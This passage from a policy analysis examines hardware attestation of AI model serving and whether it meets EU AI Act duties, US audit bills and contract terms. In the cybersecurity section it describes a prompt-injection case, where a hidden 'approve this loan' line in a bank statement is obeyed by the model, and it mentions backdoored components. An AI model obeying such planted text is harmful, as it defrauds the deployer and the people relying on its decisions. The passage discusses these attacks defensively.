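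Ansari blames product decisions rather than missing technology, and estimates that providers could comply with a mandate in two to three years. No vendor in the study offered certificates that tie each output to its input, the weights and the TEE, and Ansari puts these in a category that needs roughly 5 to 10 years of research.

That second estimate looks too long for a basic version. Phala already signs a receipt for each response, and the AIR and KNOX prototypes have tied single answers to a model hash and a hardware key. But neither prototype is a commercial service, and Ansari takes the more cautious rating when academic and vendor sources disagree. The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater examined seven of the 20 methods and agreed exactly on five.

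Anthropic and Google sign blocks of a model's reasoning so that their systems can recognise the blocks when a customer sends them back. Customers could mistake these signatures for attestation. A signature shows that the text came from the provider and hasn't changed, but it is made with the provider's own key, so it is no evidence of which hardware or weights produced the text.

Ansari's vendor documents date from 22 May 2026, before OpenAI began testing a service called Private Inference with a small group of business customers on 25 November. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* that the service processes prompts in what OpenAI calls "attested confidential environments". It is in alpha and has no general release date. IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, says OpenAI hasn't disclosed how Private Inference works or who is testing it, so it is unknown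 whether the service's evidence will identify a model.

Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, announced in September, keep a business customer's data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's own keys, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026). Automated monitoring sends warnings of misuse straight to the customer, with no review by Anthropic staff. This arrangement determines who holds the stored data but doesn't show which model processed it. Anthropic published research on attested inference in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (June 2025) but hasn't announced a product based on it.

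So the study's main finding still holds for anyone outside OpenAI's test group. A company that uses the best-known closed models has to trust the developer about which version it gets.

### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that judges a person's creditworthiness. The lender's system in the earlier examples would qualify. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as lending, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

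Three articles matter most for attestation.

Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before selling the system or putting it into service, and to keep that documentation up to date. It must include software versions, test reports signed by the people responsible, and the cybersecurity measures in place. An attested evaluation could support the test reports, and a model root hash would identify a version more precisely than a name does.

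Article 12 requires the system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system operates.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

None of the three mentions hardware attestation. A provider could offer it as evidence, but could also comply with ordinary logs, documents and security controls.

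Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, which began to apply in August 2025. Article 53 requires them to document the model, including how they trained and tested it. Article 55 adds evaluations, incident reports and adequate cybersecurity for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Neither article requires the developer to prove to a customer that the documented model is the one answering. As Ansari points out, the threshold is based on training, not on how a company serves the model afterwards.

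### Would a MAI-1 token satisfy these duties?

Fields claims that MAI-1 produces evidence "satisfying" several articles of the Act. His two most specific claims concern record-keeping and cybersecurity.

*Record-keeping.* Fields offers the chain of decision receipts as the automatic log that Article 12 requires. The receipts exceed the requirement in one respect, because the article doesn't require signatures or any other protection against later changes. A changed weights hash would also help an investigator find a modification, but it wouldn't show whether the modification was substantial.

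The receipts can't serve as the whole log, because each one holds a hash of the answer but nothing about the request. If an applicant complained that the lender's model had misread her income, the receipt would show neither the income figure nor the text of the answer. The lender would need an ordinary log for those, and could use the receipt to show that the logged answer was unaltered. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 also requires records of the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result, and MAI-1 has no fields for these.

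Fields also gets the retention period wrong. His model contract clause requires providers to keep attestation records for ten years under Article 11. The ten-year period is in Article 18 and covers technical documentation. Article 19 sets a minimum of six months for automatic logs, unless other law requires longer. At 4,800 answers a day, six months of tokens is about 880,000, compared with 17.5 million over ten years. A lender may still have to keep more under financial rules.

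Fields cites paragraphs 1, 3 and 4 of Article 15, but the detailed cybersecurity duty is in paragraph 5. That paragraph requires the system to resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance. The provider must also address several kinds of attack where appropriate.

| Attack named in Article 15 | What MAI-1 contributes |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | A hash of the data, which is equally valid for poisoned data |
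| Poisoned components, such as a base model with a backdoor | A hash that identifies the component but doesn't reveal the backdoor |
| Inputs designed to cause a mistake | Little; the drift metric might react if there were many |
| Attacks on confidentiality | A TEE hides memory from the host, but not answers that reveal secrets to a user |

If an applicant hides the sentence "approve this loan" in an uploaded bank statement and the model follows it, MAI-1 would not detect anything unusual, because the machine is genuine, the weights are the approved ones and every signature is valid. Article 15 covers this kind of weakness. The token is more useful against someone who replaces the weights on the server, provided that measured code enforces the hash.

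MAI-1's metrics also do not establish accuracy, because none of them compares the model's answers with correct ones. The claim that the token satisfies Articles 12 and 15 is therefore too strong, though the token could supply part of the evidence for each.

Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers, once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. Fields calls MAI-1 a "candidate harmonized profile" and hopes that European standards then in preparation will refer to it, but candidate status does not create this presumption.

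### Audits in the United States

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028. An audit duty doesn't by itself require a company to produce hardware evidence, but attestation would address a weakness of annual audits. An auditor who examines a model in March can't tell from that visit which model answers users in September. If the audit report recorded the model root hash and the service attested the same hash, customers could check that they were using the audited model.

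California's SB 813, in its 2025 form, would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI developers and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. Such a body could require attestation. The 2025 form of AB 1405, another California bill, would have created a public register of AI auditors. That register could help fill the gap left by MAI-1's private accreditation rules.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Six technology companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could ask for attested evidence, but the accord doesn't commit the companies to producing it.

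| Measure | Main mechanism | Place of hardware attestation |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 11, 12 and 15 | Documentation, logs and security | Not mentioned; could support compliance |
| EU AI Act, Articles 53 and 55 | Model documentation, evaluation and security | Not mentioned; could support compliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028 | An audit could use it |
| California SB 813 (2025 text) | Certification by approved private bodies | Left to the certifying body |
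| California AB 1405 (2025 text) | A register of AI auditors | Indirect; concerns the auditors |
| White House accord | Voluntary controls and outside auditors | Not among the commitments; an auditor could use it |

### Attestation by contract

A buyer can require attestation by contract without waiting for a law. Fields offers clauses for government contracts, insurance and ordinary business agreements. The business version requires level C1, a new conformance report every year, and notice within 48 hours of any RED status. Failure to maintain the level counts as a serious breach.

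He expects such clauses to spread along supply chains, as happened with PCI-DSS, the security standard for businesses that accept payment cards. Banks made that private standard unavoidable for merchants by writing it into their agreements, but they could also fine merchants who broke the rules. No buyer or insurer with similar power appears to have adopted MAI-1.

The government clause also shows the risk of accepting a level without reading what it covers. Fields says that C2's adversarial tests can serve as evidence of "red-teaming" under a federal policy on buying language models. Red-teaming normally means trying to make the model behave badly. The C2 tests mostly target the attestation evidence, using altered tokens and invalid quotes, and none of them involves trying to get a harmful answer from the model.

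For now, a buyer would do better to specify the required evidence in the contract than to specify a conformance level. A hospital's contract could list the approved model root hash, require notice before it changes, require that the system prompt be measured, and give the hospital the right to verify attestation quotes with its own software. A provider such as Tinfoil could meet most of these terms today for an open-weight model, but one that attests only its gateway could not.

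### Should a law require a level?

One reason for a mandate is that voluntary disclosure has failed. None of the model developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model in a published evaluation was the one they sold. If Ansari is right that product decisions are the main obstacle, better technology alone won't remove it, but a legal duty might. The duty would also make cheating harder, because a provider that can now swap a model by editing one setting would have to defeat the measured software or forge hardware evidence.

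A mandate could also protect users' privacy, because a regulator could verify which model answered by checking hashes and signatures, without reading anyone's prompts. Some providers might object that sealing prompts inside a TEE would stop them from detecting misuse, but OpenAI's Tetali argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and remote attestation can support both strong safeguards and privacy. A rule about model identity also needn't hide prompts from the provider, since approved software inside the TEE can still send records out of it.

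The strongest practical objection is that attested inference depends on a few chip makers. Most of the services described here rely on Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, and the main alternatives are far from ready. *OpenPcc* cites a system that runs a language model on encrypted data at about 0.2 tokens per second, or more than eight minutes for 100 tokens. Even a law that named no technology would in practice require these companies' products. If researchers broke the security of one generation of chips, as they have several times, every deployer using it could fall out of compliance on the same day.

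Users of TEEs also have to trust more than the chip. *private ai clouds are the future of inference*, a forum post that favours the approach, lists outside network operators and abuse-monitoring systems among the other things they must trust. Ansari found no method, including attestation, that was adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state.

Attestation would cost small companies the most relative to their revenue, because testing is closer to a fixed cost, while the loss of throughput grows with traffic. Fields says validation under FIPS 140-3 takes 542 days on average and costs from $50,000 to more than $200,000 per configuration. He intends MAI-1 to be cheaper, but no tester has published a price. If testing cost $100,000 a year, that would be 10% of revenue for a company earning $1 million and 0.01% for one earning $1 billion. A small lender could buy an attested service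 instead of building one, but it would have fewer providers to choose from and might not get the model it prefers.

The standards are a separate problem. A law that required C2 today would depend on a Merkle root that outsiders can't compute and a licence that one person controls. AIR has clearer rules, but its receipts contain no GPU evidence. A mandate would also not cover people who run open-weight models on their own computers, because no commercial provider is involved.

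These objections are reasons not to require a named level now, but they do not rule out every legal duty. Lawmakers could start by requiring a provider to publish a hash of each evaluated model and to record the hash of the model it serves. Auditors could then compare the two hashes, which requires no special chip, but without hardware evidence they would still depend on the provider to keep honest records. Regulators could meanwhile accept attestation as one way to prove that the served model matches the evaluated one, and require it for the riskiest uses once independent implementations of a public standard agree with each other. Any such rule would need to specify what deployers may do in the weeks after a chip's keys leak.
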